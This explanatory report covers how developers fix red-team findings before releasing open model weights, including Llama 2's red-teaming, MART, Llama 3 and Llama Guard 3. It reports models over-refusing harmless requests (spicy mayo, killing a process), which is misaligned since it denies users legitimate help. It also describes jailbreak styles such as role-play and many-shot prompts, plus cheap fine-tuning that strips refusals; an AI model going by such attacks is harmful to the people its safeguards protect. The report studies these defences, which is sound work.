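# Fixing red-team findings in AI models before their weights are released openly

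## What open release rules out, and which fixes remain

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually have testers try to provoke harmful output before release, and they usually succeed. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can respond to such a finding in many ways, for as long as the service runs. Publishing the weights removes most of those options, so the company has to fix the problem before release by changing the weights or the training data, or else delay or limit the release.

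### Weights, training and red-teaming

A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number that engineers call a weight. These weights determine what text the model produces for a given input, and they can be stored in an ordinary file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger of two open-weight models, in a file of about 65 gigabytes. Anyone with that file and a single high-end graphics processor can run the model.

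Training sets a model's weights in stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the network learns language and facts, including any chemistry in the texts. The developer then fine-tunes the network by training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of data. Refusal training is one kind of fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals or rewards the model for declining them. Since most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, refusal training mainly changes what the model does with that knowledge and tends not to remove it.

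A company normally builds a system around the finished model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Customers of a hosted service reach the model through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that passes their requests to the company's servers, and the weights never leave those servers. An open release provides the model without the system. It usually leaves out the training data and code too, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source" for most of these releases.

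Red-teaming is the search for failures by people or programs trying to cause them. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt its attacks to the model it is testing. Each finding consists of a set of prompts, the model's responses and, ideally, the pattern behind them. These findings are incomplete evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the available tools all affect what it finds, and that finding nothing does not show the risk is low.

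### One finding, five places to fix it

In an invented example, a chatbot refuses to say how to make a poisonous gas when asked outright, but explains the procedure when testers ask it to play a retired chemist reminiscing to an apprentice. This reveals two problems, which are that the model contains the dangerous knowledge and that a fictional framing gets past its refusal.

The quickest repair is to the system prompt, a standing instruction that the company's software places ahead of every conversation. An engineer can add a line to it stating that stories are no exception. The company can also change the product by switching off role-play for new accounts, capping requests, checking identities, or banning people who keep probing. These fixes work only while people use the model through the company. Someone running the weights at home writes their own system prompt, or none, and has no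 account to lose. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what the host of a closed model can still do after launch (update filters, revoke access, monitor usage, shut the system down) and notes that none of it is possible once the weights are public. A licence can still forbid making poison gas, but the developer can't see who breaks it.

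A classifier is a separate model that screens prompts and responses. It suits this finding because the recipe looks much the same with or without the fictional chemist. Some developers publish a companion classifier beside the weights. It works if the deployer switches it on, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, still credits them with preventing accidental misuse, deterring unsophisticated actors and giving downstream developers something to build on.

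Refusal training is the first fix on the list that is part of the downloaded model, so users don't have to switch it on. The developer collects role-play prompts like the chemist one, pairs them with refusals and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. But Bengio and colleagues state that malicious users can also fine-tune an open-weight model to undo its earlier safety training, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

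Downstream developers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that training on ordinary, harmless datasets can have this effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to prevent it, describes experiments that fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions and on general instructions, with no harmful examples in either set, and then tested it with harmful prompts from three public collections. In one comparison, the refusal rate dropped to between 60.5 and 65.5 percent. So a clinic that adapts the invented chatbot to answer patients' questions could lose the chemist fix without noticing, unless it reruns the red team's prompts afterwards.

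The last option, data filtering, applies earliest in development. If the developer removes the relevant chemistry from the pretraining data, the model has nothing dangerous to reveal when it plays the retired chemist. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences now available. However, Casper and colleagues conclude from the experiments so far that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes whole scientific or engineering domains, but not when it targets simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal. In the invented case, filtering would deal with the gas but leave the role-play loophole open for every other subject.

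It is also the slowest and least precise of the five. Red-teamers generally test a model after pretraining, so fixing a problem this way means repeating the most expensive stage or waiting until the next model. The fix can remove useful chemistry along with the dangerous kind. And a user can restore some of the missing knowledge without any training, by pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them once it was given the source text.

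### No recall and no forced update

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI episodes that show what a developer gives up by releasing weights openly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later it released gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot roll back that model in the same way. It acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access.

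Bengio and colleagues consider removing the file from the big hosting sites a significant barrier to casual malicious users, who may not find another copy. A motivated person will find one if anyone has stored the file or uploaded it elsewhere. Timing matters because a company can release a closed model later but can't undo an open release.

The second constraint is that the developer can't push a correction to copies people have already downloaded. Suppose the developer publishes version 1.1, in which the chemist no longer gives out recipes. On a hosted service, everyone would have it by their next message. With open weights, each deployer has to hear about the new version, test it and install it, and every product or modified copy built on 1.0 keeps the flaw until its maker does the same. Tse and colleagues worry about this most where a large share of applications is built on a few base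 models, because one flaw then appears in all of them at once. The new version can protect deployers who want the correction, but it doesn't remove 1.0 from anyone who already has it, and people who liked the chemist's recipes have every reason to keep using the old version.

Open release lets more people test a model and gives them fuller access than an API does, which Bengio and colleagues list among its benefits. Testers may therefore find many flaws only after release, when the developer can do least about them. The developer can also no longer see for itself how people use the model, so it may not learn of a failure that it would have found in the logs of a hosted service.

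### The ordinary deployer and the determined attacker

The value of a fragile safeguard depends on who is running the weights, and most people who run them are not trying to hurt anyone. A software firm that builds a homework helper wants a product that works and avoids bad publicity, so it will normally leave the refusals in place. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. The model's default behaviour therefore protects the firm and the teenagers who use its product, even if an expert could remove the safeguards in an afternoon. However, OpenAI warns that businesses will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the protections of its hosted products.

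A developer planning for a determined attacker should assume that every removable safeguard will be removed. The attacker may still be hindered if the model lacks the capability they want, or if a safeguard survives attempts to train it away. Casper and colleagues argue that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make doing so onerous. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training or editing it can withstand.

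We can learn a good deal about ordinary use from the chemist finding, but fairly little about attacks, because someone who can fine-tune the refusals away doesn't need a role-play trick. The risk from that person depends on whether the weights contain the recipe at all, and on how good the model is at the harder steps that follow it.

Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. These tiers interact, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish it, and then an ordinary user only needs to download the result. Size gives the largest open models some protection, since few people have the computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune them, but it gives very little to a model that fits on a single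 processor.

### Measuring a fix and judging a release

Developers commonly report the results of refusal training as two rates. The violation rate is the share of test prompts that draw a response breaking the developer's safety policy. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses every prompt has a violation rate of zero but is useless.

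In a made-up example, refusal training reduces violations but increases false refusals. Before the fix, 80 of 1,000 adversarial role-play prompts get a recipe out of the chatbot, a violation rate of 8 percent. After refusal training, only 10 do, or 1 percent. The developer also tests 500 harmless prompts, including a novelist's request for a laboratory scene and a parent's question about which cleaning products to keep apart. The model declines 10 of these before training and 60 after, so the false refusal rate rises from 2 percent to 12 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful the recipes were and on who uses the product.

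*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for the side effect. Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns to associate refusing with the wording of those requests, including wording that is innocent. The model then also refuses harmless prompts that share these triggers. In the invented case, the trigger might be the elderly narrator or the word "mix".

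Both rates describe the model as its developer shipped it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, see this as the key flaw in judging an open release by its refusals, because an attacker will modify the model. To address this, they tested gpt-oss with worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model to comply with harmful requests and carry them out well, then measures what it can do.

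The result can be judged by marginal or absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses measured against a fixed danger threshold, whatever else is available. If the chemist's recipe is in any public library, its marginal risk is close to zero. A model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon might also add little marginal risk if a rival had already released an equally capable one, but it would still exceed any sensible absolute threshold. The distinction is less clear in practice, because OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, the fixed line that Wallace and colleagues used, depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful "counterfactual uplift", which is itself a comparison with existing tools.

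The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that withholding it protects nobody if people can already download the same help elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because nobody can intervene effectively after an open release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar weakness. It treats virtually all current safeguards as unreliable, so it recommends conservative thresholds with an extra margin of safety for models that a developer intends to release openly.

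Bengio and colleagues raise another problem with marginal risk: small increases can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each looked acceptable when its developer made the decision. This is worse for open weights because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison, and no developer can withdraw it.

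## Llama 2: red-team prompts turned into training data

In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, a family of language models. It included base models, which had only been pretrained, and Llama 2-Chat models, which Meta had fine-tuned to hold conversations and decline harmful requests. Both sets came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version, but delayed its release for lack of time to red-team it sufficiently. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected red-team findings over several months and trained each new version of Llama 2-Chat on them.

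### The testers and their prompts

More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including Meta employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors. Some were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights or creative writing.

Meta classified adversarial prompts by topic and by style of attack. It grouped the topics into illicit and criminal activities (such as theft and human trafficking), hateful and harmful activities (such as defamation and self-harm), and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. The styles included false premises, appeals to authority, misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English. The earlier example of the retired chemist would fall under criminal activities by topic and role play by style.

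In each exercise, the testers received definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, then worked in small teams on one category or style. They labelled every conversation with the type of risk and its severity on a five-point scale. Some prompts were in languages other than English, but the testers were looking only for harmful answers in English.

The testers reported patterns as well as individual prompts. Early versions of the model gave unsafe answers without comment. Slightly later ones would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it after a phrase like "with that said". Asking for a song or a poem reliably produced content that the model refused to give when asked directly. Phrasing the request in positive, empowering language often worked too. A pattern like this is more useful to a developer than the prompt that revealed it, because annotators can write many new prompts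 that follow it.

Testers also checked whether the model could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues report only that these findings were marginal and that Meta mitigated them.

After each exercise, Meta's researchers analysed the conversations and used data from them to train the next version of the model, which the testers then attacked.

### Three ways to train on a finding

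Meta began with supervised fine-tuning on examples written by annotators. Each example paired a prompt likely to draw an unsafe response with the response the model should give. Meta told annotators to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and add useful information where possible, rather than just refuse. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model's own safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

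It then switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses instead of writing them. An annotator wrote an adversarial prompt, read two responses and chose the safer one. In 18 percent of the safety comparisons, only the chosen response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47 percent and unsafe in 35 percent, so over a third of the chosen responses were still unsafe.

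Meta used these choices to train a safety reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. It started from a copy of the chat model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. Training then minimised this quantity:

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

Here $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response, $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator marked the choice as clear-cut, which pushes the two scores further apart.

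Helpfulness had its own reward model, because the two goals can conflict: detailed bomb-making instructions are helpful to the person who asked for them. During reinforcement learning, a rule decided which of the two scores counted:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag, or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

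Meta always used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky, and for any other response that scored below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of all unsafe responses, so the tags mattered a good deal.

To train on the scores, Meta had the 70-billion-parameter model write several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the model on it. The smaller models were trained on the large model's responses. For the last version, Meta added a second algorithm, which adjusts the weights towards higher scores while penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward models become less accurate when the chat model's responses differ from those they were trained on, so annotators provided fresh data by comparing responses from the latest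 version before each new round of tuning.

Meta's third method was context distillation. The researchers found that the model answered adversarial prompts more safely when they put an instruction in front, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". Since a deployer could delete that instruction, Meta used it to generate safer responses, then fine-tuned the model on those responses paired with the original prompts, without the instruction.

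Suppose the invented chatbot stops giving out the chemist's recipe when instructed to refuse even in stories. Context distillation would train it to decline the same role-play prompt without that instruction. The fix would then be in the weights, so a deployer couldn't remove it by editing a prompt and would have to train it away.

Annotators had already labelled the prompts by risk category, so Meta could also write a specific instruction for each category. The instruction for misinformation, for example, told the model to refute the false claim and then give evidence. These specific instructions raised the safety scores more than a generic one did.

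However, the instructions made some good responses worse. One prompt asked whether the Republican Party's elephant symbol means that its members are fat and lazy. The model explained without distillation that the symbol came from a nineteenth-century cartoonist, but with distillation it gave a vague lecture on political stereotyping. Distillation on harmless prompts also led to more false refusals. Meta therefore used the method only on adversarial prompts. The safety reward model scored both responses to each prompt, and Meta kept the distilled one only if it scored higher. This protects responses that already score well, but a lecture can still replace a useful explanation if the reward model rates it as safer.

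### Fewer violations, more false refusals

At the start, each tester found an average of 1.8 prompts per hour that drew a violating response from the 7-billion-parameter model. After several rounds, the average fell to 0.45. That is a large improvement, but 350 people working at the later rate would still find more than 150 violations an hour, and an attacker who finds one can share it.

On average, each new version also declined 90 percent of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise. Meta had used data from those exercises in training, which weakens this evidence. A model can learn to decline familiar attacks without getting much better at resisting new ones.

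For the final evaluation, Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, including 623 multi-turn conversations. Three people rated each response, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and several open models. It did worst on unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer. Touvron and colleagues warn that their content standards probably favour their own model.

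In *MART*, a later paper from Meta, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge responses to adversarial prompts that Meta had collected in the same way as for Llama 2. The violation rate was 4.2 percent for the largest Llama 2-Chat and 5.7 percent for ChatGPT. On a public set of prompts from the AI company Anthropic, the rates were 1.6 and 2.0 percent. By Meta's standards, an open model had roughly matched a hosted one, at least against people who could only type prompts.

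To measure the downsides of this safety training, Meta trained six versions with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, and about 900,000 helpfulness examples each. With more safety data, average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed level, but false refusals increased. On ordinary prompts they rose from one case to eight, which is still only about 0.05 percent. On 210 borderline prompts, which contain alarming words but ask for nothing harmful, they rose from 15 to 27 percent. The model declined to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and to help someone make "a bomb drink" for a party.

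Users ran into the problem within days. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, Llama 2-Chat refused innocent questions about how to make spicy mayo and how to kill a process (stop a computer program). The newsletter suggested that Meta had trained for too long against imperfect reward models, which also teaches a model their flaws. Meta's examples are consistent with this. The safety reward model scored a plain explanation of how Ponzi schemes work at only 0.21 out of 1, while the helpfulness reward model scored it at 0.98.

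*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested the complaint with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. With its original system prompt, the largest Llama 2-Chat fully refused 38 percent of them and partly refused another 21.6 percent. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put a violent word in a harmless setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent of the 250 prompts.

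These results are compatible with Meta's 0.05 percent, because the false refusal rate depends heavily on the prompts. Someone asking for holiday tips would rarely see a refusal, while a programmer who often asks about killing processes would see many. None of the figures measures how often false refusals happened in everyday use, since nobody drew the test prompts from a sample of real conversations.

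Part of the problem was easy to fix because it came from Llama 2-Chat's default system prompt. The prompt told the model to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content, which added to the refusals it had already learned in training. Röttger and colleagues found that without this prompt, full refusals fell to 14 percent and partial ones to 15.6 percent. Meta dropped the prompt after they and others criticized it, and deployers could delete it from copies they already had. The remaining false refusals came from the weights, so reducing them took further training, which Meta did for Llama 3. In the meantime, people with harmless questions also had a reason to look for a version with the refusals removed.

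### Why Meta left toxic text in the pretraining data

Meta chose not to remove toxic text from the pretraining data, though doing so might have prevented some of these failures before refusal training. An automatic classifier scored about 0.2 percent of the documents as more likely toxic than not. Meta did exclude certain sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals.

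Touvron and colleagues give three reasons for not filtering the pretraining data heavily. A model trained on hate speech is better at tasks such as detecting it. Heavy filtering can accidentally remove text by or about some demographic groups. They also say that models pretrained on less filtered data needed fewer examples in safety tuning. However, the lighter filtering made the base model more toxic. On ToxiGen, a test built around statements about minority groups, 24.6 percent of the largest base model's outputs were toxic. Safety tuning cut this to 0.01 percent in the chat model.

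Other research supports the first two reasons. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models pretrained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies in which detoxifying the training data marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minority identities.

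The third reason is the most important for an open release, and Meta published little evidence for it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, later tested a similar idea. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a clean web dataset, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its offensive content. They then applied several detoxification methods and scored the output from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic. The best mixture was about 10 percent 4chan text:

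| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity as it runs | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The toxic text made the untreated model worse and the treated ones better, as Meta's argument would predict. But the biggest gain came from steering, which someone has to apply each time the model runs. Anyone who holds the weights can leave it out, which leaves them with the most toxic model in the table. The gain from training on preferences is in the weights, so it at least reaches every user. These experiments measure only how well detoxification works, not whether it would survive further training by an owner who wants to remove it.

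*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), one of the studies that Meta cited for its decision, supports keeping undesirable text in the data, but with labels. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence during pretraining, then asked the finished model for "good" text. In their small models, this reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback, which is closer to what Meta did.

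Meta's case is therefore fairly strong for toxicity, which a model needs to recognise in order to avoid, but much weaker for dangerous technical knowledge. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to make a poisonous gas without knowing how to make it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models pretrained on filtered data that resisted 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning on biological threats.

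### MART: automating the loop

Red-teaming with hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming (MART) automates most of it with two language models, an attacker and a target. Ge and colleagues started both from a 65-billion-parameter first-generation Llama model, which they had fine-tuned to follow instructions but not specifically for safety. People supplied about 2,400 adversarial prompts at the start, and the researchers set some of them aside for testing.

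The attacker first learned to read a malicious prompt and write another with the same topic and style. Each round then went as follows:

1. The attacker wrote new prompts based on those that had worked in the previous round.
2. The target answered them, and two reward models scored the responses for safety and helpfulness.
3. Prompts that drew responses with low safety scores became training data for the attacker.
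4. Responses that scored well on both safety and helpfulness became training data for the target, together with their prompts.

If a prompt got an unsafe response, the attacker wrote variations on it, and the researchers trained the target on its own good responses to them. Good responses were scarce in the first round, so the researchers added some through context distillation. In the last round, they had the target write several responses to each prompt, which gave them more to choose from.

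The safety reward model scored the target's violation rate on the test prompts at 31.4 percent initially, then 15.4, 10.1, 5.9 and 4.8 percent over four rounds, a drop of 84.7 percent. That figure overstates the improvement because the same reward model had selected the training data, so the target was trained on responses that this model scored well. Human raters confirmed that violations fell, but by less, from 17.2 to 8.0 percent. On the Anthropic prompts, which came from outside Meta, their ratings showed a fall from 12.1 to 4.9 percent.

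By MART's fourth round, only about 10 percent of the attacker's new prompts succeeded, and Ge and colleagues suggest that further progress would need human testers or other attack methods. The experiment covered only single prompts, not longer conversations. Llama 2-Chat, which took far more human effort, still had about half MART's violation rate on the same test prompts.

### The missing fine-tuning test

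Meta's testers and MART's attacker both used only prompts. Touvron and colleagues did not test how well Llama 2-Chat's refusals would hold up after retraining. Days after the release, Interconnects asked how fine-tuning might undo the safety restrictions.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed within months, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, that fine-tuning could reduce the largest model's refusal rate to about 1 percent on two sets of harmful requests while leaving its general abilities intact. The work cost less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. They argued that developers should make the risks of fine-tuning a core part of deciding whether to release weights.

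A developer also can't safely assume that one model's results will apply to another, even when the people fine-tuning it mean no harm. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same set of ordinary instructions caused no obvious loss of safety in a Llama 3 model but a severe loss in Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

An attacker could skip the retraining with Llama 2 because Meta had also published the base models, which it had not trained to refuse. Meta ran automatic tests of the base models' truthfulness, toxicity and bias, and advised developers to deploy them only after significant safety tuning. Interconnects questioned whether Meta had tested them as thoroughly as the chat models, since so many people would build their own models from them.

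## Llama 3 and Llama 4: fewer false refusals and a separate safety classifier

Meta released Llama 3 in 2024 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The company tried to keep the model's violations low while having it refuse fewer harmless questions than Llama 2-Chat had. It also published Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier for deployers who wanted more protection than the model gave on its own. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the model and the classifier, along with two studies of whether the model helped people plan attacks.

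### Borderline prompts in the training mix

For Llama 3, Meta collected borderline prompts, harmless requests that closely resembled adversarial ones, and paired them with helpful answers. One of Meta's borderline prompts asks how to steal the spotlight from a best friend who "always acts like the main character". A model trained only to refuse requests to steal cars and passwords may refuse this one too. When the training data also includes harmless uses of alarming words like "steal", the model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell the two kinds of request apart.

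Meta mixed these pairs into supervised fine-tuning, which otherwise followed the Llama 2 recipe, and used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas. It then trained the model on preferred and rejected responses to both kinds of prompt. This worked particularly well when the two responses were very different, presumably because the model learns little from a near-identical pair. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Human annotators made mistakes, especially where the policy was subtle, so Meta built AI tools to check their work.

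Meta tried many ratios of safety data to helpfulness data on its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, compared the resulting violation and false refusal rates, and chose a different ratio for each size. The smaller model needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the larger one. It was also worse at telling borderline prompts from adversarial ones, so reducing its violations increased its false refusals more. This tradeoff is awkward for an open release because the smaller model is the one that most people can run at home.

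Some fixes caused almost no increase in false refusals. A model that accepts very long prompts is vulnerable to an attack that fills the prompt with invented examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on conversations in which the model behaves safely despite such examples. This sharply reduced the violation rate, even when the prompt contained 256 such examples, and had little or no effect on false refusals. Few innocent users write anything that looks like this attack, which probably explains why false refusals changed so little.

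Other findings needed separate work for each language. Meta hired testers who knew particular regions, and they found that mixing languages in one conversation easily led to more violations. Safety training in English did not transfer reliably to other languages, so Meta collected adversarial and borderline prompts in each language it supported.

Meta tested the result on more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. The largest Llama 3 had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model, but a higher false refusal rate. Meta did not name the competitors because nobody outside the company could reproduce the numbers.

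### What a percentage point costs

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. New safety training cuts its violation rate by 5 percentage points and raises its false refusal rate by 1 point. The training prevents 5 bad answers but causes 999 more false refusals among the 99,900 harmless prompts, or about 200 for each bad answer prevented. That is clearly worthwhile if the bad answers would have explained how to make a nerve agent, and clearly not if they would have been rude jokes.

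The result depends heavily on how many of the prompts are harmful. If 10,000 of the 100,000 prompts were harmful, the same training would prevent 500 bad answers and refuse 900 harmless prompts. A service under constant attack should therefore accept more false refusals than a recipe app.

Putting Meta's published rates straight into this calculation would be a mistake, though, because Meta measures false refusals on borderline prompts, which are rare in ordinary use. If 2 percent of the chatbot's harmless prompts are borderline and it never refuses the others, a rise of 1 point on Meta's test means the chatbot turns away about 20 people instead of 999. The benefit may also be smaller, because Meta's adversarial prompts include sophisticated attacks, and most people who ask for something harmful will not try so hard.

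Meta can't measure these proportions for the thousands of products that other people build on Llama, so it has to choose one balance for products as different as a children's homework helper and a crime novelist's writing tool.

### The uplift studies

Meta also measured uplift, the extra risk that Llama 3 adds compared with existing technology such as web search. Uplift is a form of marginal risk, and it is more informative than refusal rates about the risk from people who will fine-tune the refusals away.

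To measure how much the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 helps people hack, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without. Each attempted a simulated hacking challenge with internet access, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both internet access and the model. Neither the novices nor the experts completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model.

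Everyone worked without the model first, so any benefit from practice should have made Llama 3 look more useful than it was, which makes the negative result a little more convincing. But the second challenge may have been harder than intended, which would hide a real benefit from the model. Meta describes no comparison group that did both challenges without the model, which would have separated the model's effect from the effects of practice and difficulty.

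Meta also let the two larger models attack a vulnerable computer on their own, in 20 runs for one and 23 for the other. They were good at identifying the services the computer was running, but they never broke in.

The study of chemical and biological weapons used teams of two, some with no formal scientific training and others with some training and practical experience. Each team spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack, covering every stage from acquiring the material to delivering it. The control teams had only the internet. The others also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, detail, likelihood of avoiding detection and likelihood of success.

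The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher, either overall or when Meta split the results by scenario type (chemical or biological) and by model size (70 billion parameters or the largest). Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

The control teams show what people could do without the model, and the extra tools gave the model a fair chance to be useful. But Meta does not report how many teams took part, what they scored or how large a difference the study could have detected. "No significant uplift" may therefore mean almost no effect, or a moderate one that the study was too small to confirm. The comparisons within subgroups are weaker still, because each involved fewer teams. Writing a plan is also different from carrying it out in a laboratory, where the model might help more or not at all.

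Meta describes adding tools to Llama 3 but not removing its refusals, which is the study's biggest gap for an open release. If the model declined some of the teams' questions, the study measured the uplift from Llama 3 as Meta shipped it. Someone with the weights could remove those refusals first. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss was meant to reproduce that situation.

### Llama Guard 3

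Llama Guard 3 is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text instead of chatting. It can read the user's prompt, the main model's response, or both, and it flags text that falls into a harm category. Thirteen of its categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate and sexual content
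- defamation, privacy, intellectual property, elections and specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice)

Meta added a fourteenth for attempts to misuse a tool that runs code.

Llama Guard 3 cut violations by an average of 65 percent across Meta's tests, but it also increased false refusals. The table gives the changes for the 405-billion-parameter model in four of the eight languages that Meta tested. The changes are relative to the model's own rates, so a fall of 50 percent means half as many violations.

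| Language | Change in | Screening prompts | Screening responses | Screening both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Violations | −76% | −75% | −86% |
| | False refusals | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| German | Violations | −57% | −60% | −77% |
| | False refusals | +32% | +14% | +37% |
| Hindi | Violations | −54% | −54% | −71% |
| | False refusals | +60% | +14% | +62% |
| French | Violations | −38% | −45% | −59% |
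| | False refusals | +27% | +4% | +29% |

Screening only the responses looks like the best choice for many deployers. In English, it removed almost as many violations as screening both prompts and responses, but added only about a quarter as many false refusals. It probably adds fewer because an alarming question often gets a harmless answer, and the classifier can detect that only once the answer exists.

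Relative figures can make the increase in false refusals seem larger or smaller than it is. In the example of 100,000 prompts, an increase of 102 percent means roughly 1,000 more refusals if the chatbot originally wrongly refused 1 percent of harmless prompts, but about 50 more if it wrongly refused 0.05 percent.

The results for individual categories probably rest on very few cases. For hate in English, Llama Guard 3 cut violations by 36 percent when it screened prompts, 82 percent when it screened responses and 91 percent when it did both. Those percentages match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11. The figures for child sexual exploitation (53, 47 and 59 percent) match 9, 8 and 10 out of 17. If the counts were that small, deployers can't rely much on the differences between categories. Violations involving indiscriminate weapons did not change, which may mean that the classifier missed them or that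 there were none left to catch.

Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 17.6 percent of harmless examples in tests where the main model used tools such as web search, compared with 4 percent in ordinary English text. Meta released two narrower filters alongside it. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to override the model's instructions, and Code Shield looks for insecure code.

### A choice for the deployer

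The argument for a separate classifier is that deployers know their users and Meta doesn't. A sexual health service can switch off the category for sexual content and keep the other thirteen. A tool for novelists can switch off the category for violent crimes, and a homework helper can block all fourteen. None of them has to retrain the main model, whereas refusals trained into its weights would be the same for all three. A deployer can also switch to a better classifier without changing the main model.

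A common objection is that anyone running the weights can leave the classifier off, so none of the reductions in the table apply to someone who wants help with a crime. Honest deployers may also leave it out because it costs money to run. Llama Guard 3 has as many parameters as the smallest Llama 3, so a hobbyist who runs that model needs nearly twice the memory to run both. Meta published a compressed version that is over 40 percent smaller and about as accurate, which reduces the added expense but doesn't eliminate it.

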